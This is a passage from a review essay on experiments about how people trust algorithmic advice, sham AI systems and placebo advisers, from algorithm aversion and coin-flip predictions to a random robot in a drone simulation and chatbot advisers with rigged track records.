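The opposite effect, algorithm aversion, became well known through a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Logg and colleagues report that participants in those experiments chose between an algorithm's estimate and a human one, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than a person. They forgave human mistakes more readily, and they lost accuracy as a result.

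The two findings are compatible because they concern trust before and after people see an algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the studies of appreciation had seen no evidence of how well the algorithm performed. In the 2015 experiments, people without such evidence either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent, and aversion appeared only after people had watched it err. Logg and colleagues complain that later authors cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which its authors never claimed. Seeing mistakes does not always cause aversion, either. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 study in which people still preferred an "expert system" to a human adviser after seeing it err.

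Losing faith in a tool after a mistake helps separate validated tools from placebos for a while, because placebos make more mistakes. In the extreme case, users drop any tool at its first wrong answer. After five yes-or-no cases, about 33% of them will still be using a validated tool that is right 80% of the time, and 3% will still be using a placebo. After 20 cases, almost none will still have the placebo, but only about 1% will still have the validated tool. To tell the tools apart for longer, users also have to count the right answers and compare the tool's record with that of the alternative, which is often their own unaided judgement.

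In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues gave people advice that was correct half the time and double the true number the other half. People gave the doubled figures less weight, by about 0.11 when the advice was attributed to the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it was attributed to the algorithm. The larger drop for the algorithm resembles the algorithm aversion reported in 2015. The drop in both cases shows that people noticed something was wrong with at least some of the advice.

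Participants who noticed that advice was bad and gave it less weight could still be misled by it. Suppose a picture shows 100 people and a participant first guesses 90. With correct advice and a weight of 0.40, the final answer is 94. With advice of 200 and a weight of only 0.26, it is 119, a larger error because the advice is so much further from the first guess. How much less weight people gave bad advice also depended on the difficulty of the picture. The most natural reading of the published coefficients is that people gave bad advice less weight than good advice on the easy pictures, but about the same weight on the hard ones.

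Advice that is always either correct or exactly doubled is not a placebo, because it tracks the size of the crowd. Participants could also spot a doubled figure by looking at the picture, as a radiologist can spot a mark on a pacemaker wire. We can't tell whether they lowered their opinion of the source without knowing how they treated its correct figures afterwards.

### Advice of unknown reliability

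A more recent experiment more closely resembles the situation of someone who sees an unexplained score on a screen. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents photographs of 160 faces, half of people over 21 and half of people under 21. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw a message from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

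The messages came from a real image model that was right 76% of the time. Half of the participants received no information about it. At the end, they estimated on average that it had been right 67% of the time, though their estimates varied widely (standard deviation 22 percentage points). The other half had read the true figure at the start, but their average estimate was still only 68%.

Participants left their answer unchanged after the advice in 79% of cases, often because it agreed with what they already thought, and 32 of them never changed an answer. They moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. If a stated probability above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", they were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, and would have done better on average by copying the AI.

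The changes participants did make followed an odd pattern. Those who were almost certain that a person was under 21, putting the probability of "over" at 2.5% on average, raised it to 32% when the AI disagreed. Those who had said something between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points. Bayes' rule would produce nearly the reverse. The model gave the "over" message for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not, so the message should multiply the odds by 2.75. If the AI's errors are independent of the participant's, a belief of 2.5% should rise to about 7% and a belief of 45% to about 69%. The large changes may be more sensible than they look, since someone who says 2.5% may know that such confident answers are often wrong, but the small changes are harder to justify.

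Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule described the averages much better. It treats the message "more likely over 21" as a claim that the probability is at least 50%. People whose answer is already at least 50% keep it, and everyone else moves part of the way to 50%. The estimated move is 56% of the distance, so the rule predicts that an answer of 2.5% will rise to 29%, close to the 32% that participants gave. The rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in the answers, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule. However, the Bayesian version fitted about a third of individuals better than a variant of the simple rule did.

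This matters for placebos because the simple rule includes no estimate of how often the adviser is right, so someone who applied it mechanically would also move 56% of the way towards a random message. Participants did not apply it quite so mechanically, since those who believed the AI was more accurate moved further, but the difference was small. An extra ten percentage points of believed accuracy went with about 0.03 more weight on the advice, compared with an average weight of 0.34. At that rate, a participant who thought the AI was no better than a coin flip would have given its advice only about 0.06 less weight than one who thought it was right 67% of the time. Kovach and colleagues did not manipulate these beliefs separately, so the relation may not be causal.

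Participants could judge whether the AI was informative only by how often it agreed with their own answers. By the earlier formula, a participant of average accuracy would agree with this AI on about 90 of the 160 faces and with a placebo on about 80. A placebo would reach 90 by luck about 7% of the time. Even someone who kept a perfect tally would therefore have had only weak evidence that the AI was informative, so an estimate of 67% must have depended a good deal on what participants assumed about AI before they began. Kovach and colleagues did not give any group random recommendations, so it is unknown whether people would have given a placebo the same 67%.

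### Paying for forecasts

People may look at free advice even if they expect little from it, so asking them to pay is a stricter test of their expectations. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 311 students in Osaka saw charts with a year of prices for unnamed American stocks and forecast each stock's price 30 days ahead. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error took off one point. After ten charts, the students could buy advice and forecast the same ten again.

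Each student stated the highest price they would pay for advice, from 0 to 10 points. For each chart, a computer then drew a price at random, and the student bought the advice at that price if it was no higher than their limit. Students had a reason to state their true limit, because a higher one would not lower the price and would only add purchases they would rather not make. One group could buy the forecasts of a machine-learning algorithm, another the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third the average forecast of 233 students at their own university.

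| Source of advice | Average limit | Average gain in accuracy with advice | Highest limit at which buying broke even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 points | 0.07 points | 0 |
| Analysts | 4.21 points | 0.94 points | 1.94 |
| Students | 3.02 points | 1.21 points | 1.11 |

The students offered the most for the algorithm's advice, although its forecasts were the worst of the three. They offered only marginally significantly more for it than for the analysts' advice (p = 0.095), so it is safer to conclude that they valued the algorithm at least as highly as the professionals. They offered clearly less for advice from fellow students, whose average forecast was about as good as the analysts'. They also relied more on the sources they valued more. After buying the advice, they moved their forecasts about 0.8 of the way towards those of the algorithm or the analysts, and 0.57 of the way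 towards those of their peers.

The algorithm's forecasts in Hanaki and colleagues' experiment were close to useless to these buyers, who improved by about half a point even on the charts for which they received no advice. But the algorithm was not built as a placebo, unlike the predictions of coin flips that other researchers have sold people. Many theories of financial markets imply that no forecast made from past prices is worth buying, so students who believed them should have offered nothing for any of the three.

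Students in the first experiment had little chance to correct these first beliefs through experience, because they saw their results only after the whole set, and those with low limits had seen hardly any advice. Their limits for a second set of charts kept the same order. So Hanaki and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 201 participants and 20 charts, in which everyone saw the advice, the real price and the size of each error after every chart, whether or not they had bought advice. They also tested whether an impressive description had inflated the first offers, by telling some participants only that the source was an "algorithm" or a "human expert". The shorter description made no significant difference. This time people offered similar amounts for the two sources, and they moved further towards the analysts' forecasts than the algorithm's.

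In response to the feedback, participants offered more for the algorithm when advice they had bought had improved their forecasts, and less when their forecasts had improved without it. Their offers for the analysts did not reliably change in this way. The feedback also showed whether the advice had repaid its price, but participants did not change their offers for either source in response, and on average they kept buying at a loss. Their own forecasts improved by about two points between the first ten charts and the last ten, and over those last ten the algorithm's advice no longer brought a measurable gain.

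Offers for the algorithm fell by about 0.04 points per chart, or 0.8 points over the experiment. Participants who had read the full description started at 3.03 points on average and were still overpaying at the end. If their offers had kept falling linearly, which is not certain, they would have reached zero after about 74 charts.

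## Experiments with worthless forecasts and sham systems

The algorithm that students in Osaka overpaid for made poor forecasts, but it based them on real prices. In other experiments, researchers have given people advice that the researchers knew was worthless. The oldest of these experiments concern psychological tests. As with risk scores, people who read the results can rarely check them.

### Personality sketches and invalid test signs

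In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving a personality questionnaire to his class of 39 students. A week later he gave them all the same character sketch, which seemed to be based on their individual answers. He had taken most of its 13 statements from an astrology book, and they suit almost anybody, such as the statement that the reader tends to be self-critical. The students rated how well the sketch described them at about 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

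The participants may have been right that the sketch described them well, but that is no evidence that the test was valid, because a sketch that fits everyone gives no information about any particular person. The program that prints "20%" for every defendant has the same defect. Participants could have detected the placebo by looking at a neighbour's sketch, but not by thinking about their own, however carefully.

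Seeing many people's results does not ensure that clinicians notice when a sign means nothing. In *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967), Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which features they had noticed when patients with various symptoms drew a picture of a person. Many reported, for instance, that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, although research had not confirmed such links. The Chapmans then showed students a series of drawings, each with a note of the patient's supposed symptoms, and arranged the pairs so that the features and symptoms were unrelated. The students reported much the same links as the clinicians. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation and explained it by associations that people already have, such as the one between eyes and watchfulness.

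The Chapmans' 1969 paper, *Illusory Correlation as an Obstacle to the Use of Valid Psychodiagnostic Signs*, comes closer to comparing a good tool with a placebo. It examined the use of the Rorschach inkblot test to detect male homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. Research had supported a few answers as signs of homosexuality, but these had no obvious connection with sex. Clinicians mostly named other answers, which seemed relevant but had failed in research. Students who looked through invented records also reported the plausible signs and missed the valid ones, even when the Chapmans had made only the valid signs correlate with homosexuality in the records.

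Those students saw informative and uninformative signs together and picked the uninformative ones. However, the signs differed in how plausible they looked, whereas a shuffled risk score looks just like the real one. The result is most relevant to tools whose errors match what the user already suspects, such as the one that flags tattoos.

### Buying predictions of coin flips

In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) asked 378 students in Thailand and Singapore to bet on five coin flips, which no adviser could have any skill at predicting. Students started with 100 tokens in Thailand and 300 in Singapore, and a winning bet returned double the stake. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer came to the front for each flip. Every desk had five numbered envelopes, each with a prediction for one flip. Before a flip, a student could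 pay 10 tokens to open that round's envelope. Those who did not pay opened it for free afterwards, so everyone learned whether the prediction had been right.

For the first flip, half of the envelopes contained a prediction of heads and half a prediction of tails. Powdthavee and Riyanto split each half again for the second flip, and so on. However the coins landed, about one student in 16 was bound to see four correct predictions in a row, and 23 students did. The magician Derren Brown had used the same method on British television in 2008 to give one person six winning horse-racing tips in a row.

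Fifty-five students bought a prediction for the first flip, before the predictions had any track record. Powdthavee and Riyanto excluded them because they might have misunderstood the set-up or believed from the start that coin flips are predictable. Of the other students whose first prediction had been right, about 9% paid for the second. After four correct predictions, 43% paid for the fifth, compared with only 1% to 4% of students whose predictions had been partly right and partly wrong. Depending on the round, 72% to 89% of buyers bet in line with the prediction. Students who did well on a test of probability responded to a streak of correct predictions about as much as the others.

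Powdthavee and Riyanto treat these purchases as an error because nobody can predict a fair coin, but even a slight initial belief that the envelopes work can justify the price. Suppose a student plans to bet 100 tokens and thinks there is a 1 in 145 chance that, through some trick, the envelopes are always right. Four correct predictions multiply the odds of this by 16, from 1:144 to 1:9. She now sees a 10% chance of a sure win, which is worth 10 tokens on her bet, the same as the price of the envelope. The experiment did involve a trick, but it did not help predict the next flip.

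By this reasoning, four wrong predictions should also attract buyers, since an envelope that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right. After four wrong predictions, 17% paid, well below the 43% but above the figure for mixed records. Perhaps some students did reason this way but thought an always-wrong envelope less plausible from the start.

A decade later, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore, with two variations. Some students saw a diagram before the first bet showing how the researchers had divided up the predictions. Some donated 10 points to the charity CARE International instead of paying the researchers the same amount for a prediction. The table shows the share who bought or donated after an unbroken run of correct predictions.

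| | Paying, no explanation | Paying, with explanation | Donating, no explanation | Donating, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After three correct predictions | 27.3% | 12% | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| After four correct predictions | 36.3% | 16% | 90% | 45.5% |

The explanation seems to have worked on the students who paid. A run of three correct predictions raised the chance of buying by 18 percentage points in the group without the explanation and made no measurable difference in the group with it. But only 44 students had four correct predictions, and the percentages in the bottom row fit 4 of 11, 2 of 12, 9 of 10 and 5 of 11 people. Among those who paid, the difference made by the explanation is about two students after four correct predictions, and 6 of 22 against 3 of 25 after three.

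The donations are harder to interpret because a student may simply like the charity. That can't fully explain them, since Powdthavee and colleagues estimate that the 90% figure is almost 80 points higher than the rate among students with a mixed record. They suggest that people hoped a good deed would keep their luck going. If so, some donors wanted the predictions even though they knew the predictions were random.

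Students who bought or donated also staked more on the flip, by 27% in the third round and 40% in the fifth. They lost only the price of the advice by following it, since a fair coin is equally likely to land on either side. Worthless advice does more harm when it replaces a judgement that was better than chance.

### A mood meter driven by chance

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, used a sham algorithm that appeared to rate people's feelings, about which people themselves have better evidence than any algorithm. Participants wrote about three events that had affected them emotionally in the past three days. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved on the screen, and the page described it as the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved up or down at random with each word of more than four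 characters. It did not respond to shorter words, so that it would seem to ignore uninformative ones like "the" and "of".

The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate". This is weak evidence, because there were only 12 participants and Springer and colleagues used the first four to improve the system. The comments are more useful, because many participants had tested the meter and still found it fairly accurate. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and took this as a sign that the algorithm recognized these as positive words, although a random gauge would rise both times in one of four such tests. The same participant eventually concluded that the meter was wrong, but others made excuses for it. One who disagreed with the reading wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another thought that the text alone deserved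 a more neutral reading. Springer and colleagues interpret such comments as a belief that the meter could detect the writer's real mood, beyond what the words expressed.

When users can explain a mismatch away like this, they no longer count it as evidence against the tool. The meter was also sometimes right by chance. Its random steps added up to a drift towards one end of the scale, so someone who had had a bad week had a fair chance of seeing the gauge finish on the negative side. Those users got a roughly correct verdict and had no particular reason to doubt it after one session. Pasting in the same paragraph twice would have been a better test.

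### Sham assistance and the placebo effect

In medicine, a placebo effect is an improvement that comes from a patient's expectation that a treatment will help. Several experiments have looked for a similar effect with sham AI that gives no advice but supposedly makes a task easier in some other way. Because users have no advice to follow, any improvement has to come from their own attention, effort or confidence. Believing in such a system is different from believing a worthless forecast, and may even help the user.

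In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people unscramble letters into English words. They recruited 369 people for the first experiment but analysed only 255, mainly because many of the others had failed questions about the instructions. Everyone received the same 20 puzzles in random order. One group read that nothing would adjust the difficulty. A second group read that the puzzles would become easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. The third group read that an AI would adjust the difficulty by reading their heart rate and emotions through the webcam.

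The group with the supposed error-based system expected to do better than the group with no supposed help, and rated its own performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no reliable effect on either rating. Neither story changed actual performance. Participants solved 70.6% of the puzzles with no supposed help, 71.1% with the error-based system and 67.6% with the webcam system, and these differences were well within chance.

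Participants could check only the error-based story, by watching whether an easier puzzle followed a mistake. Yet those told it agreed more than the control group that the difficulty had adapted well (4.30 against 3.54 on a 7-point scale). Kosch and colleagues suggest that people noticed the cases that fitted the story. The random order would have produced many such cases, because people make most of their mistakes on long words, and the word after a long one is usually shorter. Likewise, the word after an easy success is usually longer.

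In a second experiment, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with the sham webcam system and 40 without it. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24.5 and 24.3. They predicted their performance with the sham almost perfectly and underestimated how well they would do without it.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a larger benefit from the sham system tended to do relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). This could be a placebo effect in people who believed in the system, but practice alone could also produce such a correlation. Participants gave their second forecast after finishing the first set of puzzles, so those who felt they were improving may have forecast a better second set and then achieved one, whichever system came second.

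*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested a natural remedy, lowering expectations, in a laboratory experiment with a sham AI. The researchers told one group that the system had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users. They told the other group that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was unreliable. In each trial, a letter appeared for a twentieth of a second and participants had to say which of two letters it was. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the system adapt the pace of the task. Each person did 200 trials with the system "active" and 200 with it "inactive".

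The bad reviews made little difference. The 64 participants across both groups estimated, on average, 142 correct answers with the AI and 130 without it. This time, performance also differed slightly. With the sham active, participants responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. In this model, the gain came from faster gathering of evidence, together with a slightly higher threshold, meaning a little more caution.

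This is the best evidence here that a sham can improve people's work, but it is fragile. The 7-millisecond gain is much smaller than the 23 milliseconds participants gained between the first and second halves of the session. The analysis allowed people to differ in average speed but not in how strongly the sham affected them, which can make a small average effect look more certain than it is. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, and the gain was no larger among believers than among doubters. The sham did not detectably change workload ratings or skin conductance, so there is no direct sign that people tried harder.

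High expectations may persist partly because people don't take in the description. In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative version, but only half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The untested group expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI than without it. The tested group expected about 3 more, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The tested group still expected to be somewhat faster and better overall with the AI, so Kloft and colleagues seem right that people arrive optimistic about AI, but a warning works better when people have to show that they understood it.

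The most recent of these studies used an ordinary computer mouse. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students, nearly all from technical subjects, click on targets with the same mouse under three conditions. In one condition, the software appeared to connect to a predictive model that would smooth the cursor's path. In another, participants rested their free hand on a fake sensor that supposedly used their pulse and sweat to guide the cursor. The researchers also staged a small connection error to make the deception convincing.

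The students expected much more of the two "AI" mice, which they rated 5.57 and 5.64 on a 7-point scale, than of the plain one, which they rated 3.61. Von Felten and colleagues measured actual performance using Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing that defines the difficulty of reaching a target, in bits, as log₂(2 × distance ÷ width). Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives a speed, which was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the sham ones. Error rates, perceived workload and usability ratings did not differ reliably. One of the two statistical tests did detect a lower usability score for the sensor version, about ten points below the plain mouse, so if anything the more elaborate story made the mouse seem less usable.

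In interviews, many participants nonetheless described the predictive mouse as smoother or faster, and one liked not having to move their hand as far. None suspected deception, even when the interviewer asked directly. A sample of 28 could have missed a small effect, but the speeds differed by only about 1%. A court or hospital might collect similar praise when it asks staff whether a new tool helps.

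A placebo effect that really improved decisions would make a decision-support tool harder to evaluate. Suppose caseworkers are right in 70% of cases without a tool, 72% with a sham score and 75% with a validated one. A study that compares each score only with no tool would find that both help. But two of the five percentage points gained with the validated score would come from something like closer reading of the files, and only three from the information in the score. A score could also lower accuracy by making people take less care.

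### A robot that disagreed at random

The sham assistants could not lead anyone to a wrong answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a robot that could, in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

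The robot agreed with the participant in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the right answer. It warned participants at the start that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants received no feedback on whether their decisions were correct. In Experiment 1, 66 people sat with a life-sized humanoid robot and 69 saw it as a projection. The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often people deferred to it. Experiment 2 was run online with a larger, more varied group.

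| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers repeated when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These people started out well above chance but lost much of that advantage by following a machine's random advice. In Experiment 1, their accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%, averaged across trials with agreement and disagreement.

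Participants were selective about when they gave way. Because the disagreements were random, first answers should have been about as accurate in those trials as in the rest. On that assumption, participants in Experiment 1 abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Confidence helped them choose. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed. But most first answers were correct, so switching still reduced accuracy. In every 100 disagreements, participants abandoned about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones.

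The figures for Experiment 2 are less consistent, though they still show a large loss of accuracy. If participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy should have fallen to about 45%. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants were less likely to reverse right answers than wrong ones, which should have kept accuracy above 45%, but they give it as 41.3%.

Experiment 2 also varied how human the robot seemed, using three groups. Participants reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid on screen, 68.9% with a machine with a camera that spoke in the same way, and 65.1% with the same machine when its verdicts appeared in a text box. The talking robots were only slightly more persuasive than plain text, which makes the result more relevant to a score on a court form.

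The robot affected participants' confidence as well as their answers. In both experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed with it became about 16 points more confident, although the robot's agreement meant nothing. A placebo can raise confidence even in someone whose decisions it never changes. For example, a judge who has already decided to detain a defendant may feel surer after seeing a random risk score of 9.

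Holbrook and colleagues argue that people deferred to the robot mostly because they thought it was competent, rather than out of politeness or because they felt the researchers wanted them to. In Experiment 2, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who thought it more capable than themselves reversed their decisions more often. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent also deferred to it more. However, they rated its intelligence after the simulation, so some may have rated it highly because they had followed it.

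Given that belief, deferring was sensible. When someone who is right 72% of the time disagrees with a robot that is right 80% of the time, the robot will be correct in 61% of such disagreements if their errors are independent. Participants would have found it hard to tell that the robot was faulty. Holbrook and colleagues remark that they might have recognised this because it disagreed with them half the time, but a robot with 80% accuracy would have agreed with them in seven or eight of the 12 trials on average, and the random one agreed in six. The participants' mistake was their initial belief about the robot, and the experiment gave them almost no evidence to correct it.

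### The missing comparison with a working tool

Almost all of these experiments show that people accept a placebo, but few can show that people fail to tell it from a validated tool, because most didn't include one. In computing research, Kosch and colleagues distinguish placebo studies, which compare a sham with no system, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a sham with a working system. They searched a large library of papers in the field and found 27 relevant ones on placebos, of which only four had compared a sham with a working system.

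There can be good reasons to leave out a working tool. Von Felten and colleagues omitted a mouse with real AI assistance because they wanted to measure the effect of the label alone, and using a mouse that helped might have changed how participants approached the next one. For the coin flips, a valid adviser is impossible. But the robot experiment also lacked an accurate robot, so we don't know whether participants would have reversed their answers for one more than 58.3% of the time.

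The coin-flip experiments suggest that people do respond to quality when they can see a record. Students who saw four correct predictions were far more likely to buy than students who saw a mixed record. This was a mistake because nobody can predict a fair coin, but buying after four correct answers out of four would work quite well with advisers who might have real skill. An adviser who is right 80% of the time passes that test 41% of the time, and a placebo passes 6% of the time.

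Even with an accurate robot for comparison, a higher reversal rate would not show that participants could tell it from the random one. An accurate robot disagrees mostly when the participant is wrong, and people give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. If participants reversed 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when either robot disagreed, they would reverse in about 64% of disagreements with a robot that was 80% accurate, compared with 58% for the random one, without having noticed any difference between the two. Experiments that vary an adviser's accuracy have to separate this effect from a change in what people believe about the adviser.

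## Experiments that vary how accurate the tool is

Researchers can test whether experience has changed what people believe about an adviser by giving advisers different track records, then asking every participant the same kind of final question, on which the adviser always contradicts the participant. If people defer more to one adviser than to another, the different records must be the cause.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used this design in four experiments.

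### Four questions to build a record and one to test it

Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, and stated their confidence in every answer. The researchers chose hard questions, and participants in the first experiment got only 49% right. Each person then discussed five questions with an advisor, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct.

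The first four conversations established the adviser's record. They covered questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. Some participants had an adviser that argued for the right answer all four times, some had one that was right twice, and some had one that was wrong all four times. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and Jones and colleagues recorded how many participants switched to the adviser's answer.

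On a question with two options, the adviser that is right half the time is the placebo, because its answers carry no information. The adviser that is always wrong is as informative as the one that is always right, since anyone who noticed the pattern could be right every time by choosing the opposite answer. Comparing the always-wrong adviser with the always-right one shows whether people react to a bad record. We need the comparison with the 50% adviser to find out whether they can tell a good tool from a worthless one.

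The table shows the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. "Feedback" means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and form of advice | Feedback | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times out of 4 | Right 0 times out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation with AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation with AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
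| 3, conversation with AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation with AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint from AI | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint from AI | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, conversation with AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, conversation with a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages can be compared within a row but not always between rows, because the test questions differed. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question (just over 20% on average). In the third, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95%). In the fourth, it was another question they had answered confidently (90%), but about half of them had answered it wrong.

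The third experiment is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive it or not. Among those who had conversations and received feedback, 67% followed the helpful adviser and 21% followed the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.351). Almost half of the students in this second group thus let an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row talk them out of a correct answer they had been nearly certain of.

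Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and that people lose it after seeing errors, rather than gaining it after seeing successes. Similarly, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that human advisers' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain. But the new experiments also suggest that people can gain trust. In the third experiment, participants followed the helpful adviser more often with feedback than without it (67% against 38%). In the fourth, participants followed the AI on 74% of first questions when it had no record and was as likely to be wrong as right. After a perfect record the figure was 90% (p = 0.041), although the increase was not significant in another version of the analysis (p = 0.098).

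### The helpful adviser against the placebo

The first experiment did not settle whether people could tell the helpful adviser from the placebo. The 15-point gap in how often participants adopted each adviser's answer was not significant (p = 0.086). Their confidence moved significantly further towards the helpful adviser's answer (48 points on a 100-point scale) than towards the placebo's (30 points; p = 0.026). Only 84 people took part in the comparison, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in how often they adopted the answers.

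The result was clearer in the fourth experiment, which used the newer GPT-5 and recruited members of the public instead of students. Of the 63 people with a helpful AI adviser, 90% adopted its answer, compared with 55% of the 77 who had the placebo (p < 0.001), so these participants did respond to whether the adviser was informative. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, the rates were 90% with the helpful adviser and 88% with the placebo.

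Following a placebo 55% of the time did these participants little harm. About half of their own answers to the test question were wrong, so someone who switched to a random answer did no worse on average.

In the fourth experiment, other participants played the adviser, and a good record did not help them much. People followed advisers with a perfect record 51% of the time, compared with 45% for those with a mixed record (p = 0.500). The human advisers had to defend answers that they often did not understand. When they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Jones and colleagues suggest that these poor explanations cancelled out the benefit of having been right. A validated tool with confusing explanations might lose the benefit of its record in the same way.

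The one-line hints resemble a risk score more than the conversations do, because they stated an answer without giving reasons. Participants followed the hints much less often than the conversations, but feedback still led them to follow the good source more than the bad one. An adviser's record can therefore affect how much people follow it even when they haven't built a relationship with it through conversation.

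### How much four answers can reveal

Distinguishing an adviser that is always right from a coin toss is about the easiest version of the problem. Most real tools make many mistakes, so a short record is much weaker evidence of whether they work. A validated tool with 65% accuracy gets exactly two of four answers right 31% of the time, and a placebo does so 37.5% of the time. That result should therefore multiply a user's odds that the tool is a placebo by only about 1.2. A user who gave up on any tool with two or more errors in its first four cases would also abandon 44% of validated tools with this accuracy.

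The experiments show that people can use feedback when the difference in quality is extreme, but they don't show how people would respond to the smaller differences between real tools over dozens of cases. Jones and colleagues also did not pay participants for correct answers, and people with more at stake might have examined the advice more carefully.

The results without feedback show that people did not infer the adviser's quality from its arguments, but they leave open whether people could have learned it from agreement over a longer period. By design, each adviser agreed with the participant on exactly two of the first four questions, whether it was right every time or never, so participants could not judge its accuracy by counting agreements.

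### Noticing errors without doubting the adviser

People who received no feedback were still more likely to follow the AI when it was arguing for the truth. In the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. When the advice was a one-line hint, participants adopted true answers no more often than false ones (25% against 32%), so they were probably responding to the conversation. This may be partly because GPT-4.5 sometimes stopped defending the false answer. Across the experiments, the AI advisers abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, and almost never when they were defending the truth.

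By the fifth question, though, the adviser that had argued for four false claims was as persuasive as the one that had argued for four true ones. Participants had rejected bad advice without trusting its source less, or at least without acting on that lower trust. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

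Participants' ratings of the adviser did not always match how they used it. After the first experiment, they estimated the placebo had been wrong more often than the helpful adviser (4.6 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale), yet said they would be almost as willing to follow it in real life (3.9 against 4.1). After the second experiment, in which people had followed all the advisers equally, they still reported more errors from the placebo than from the helpful adviser (4.0 against 3.0). Some participants had apparently formed an impression of the placebo's quality that did not affect their decisions.

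Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, found the opposite in an oil-drilling game, where people's ratings were less sensitive to the tool's quality than their behaviour was. Players saw a map of 1,024 squares with a hidden amount of oil under each and could drill 25 of them. They lost points for drilling in forest but not in desert. Before each click, a decision-support tool recommended a square, and afterwards the player learned what the chosen square had yielded. More than 400 people took part. Those with a tool played three maps, each with a version of low, medium or high accuracy. Solans and colleagues made the weaker versions by moving the accurate version's recommendations a random distance.

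| Accuracy of the tool | Median score per click from the tool alone | Median score per click from players with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 | 70 |
| Medium | 48 | 75 |
| High | 74 | 77 |

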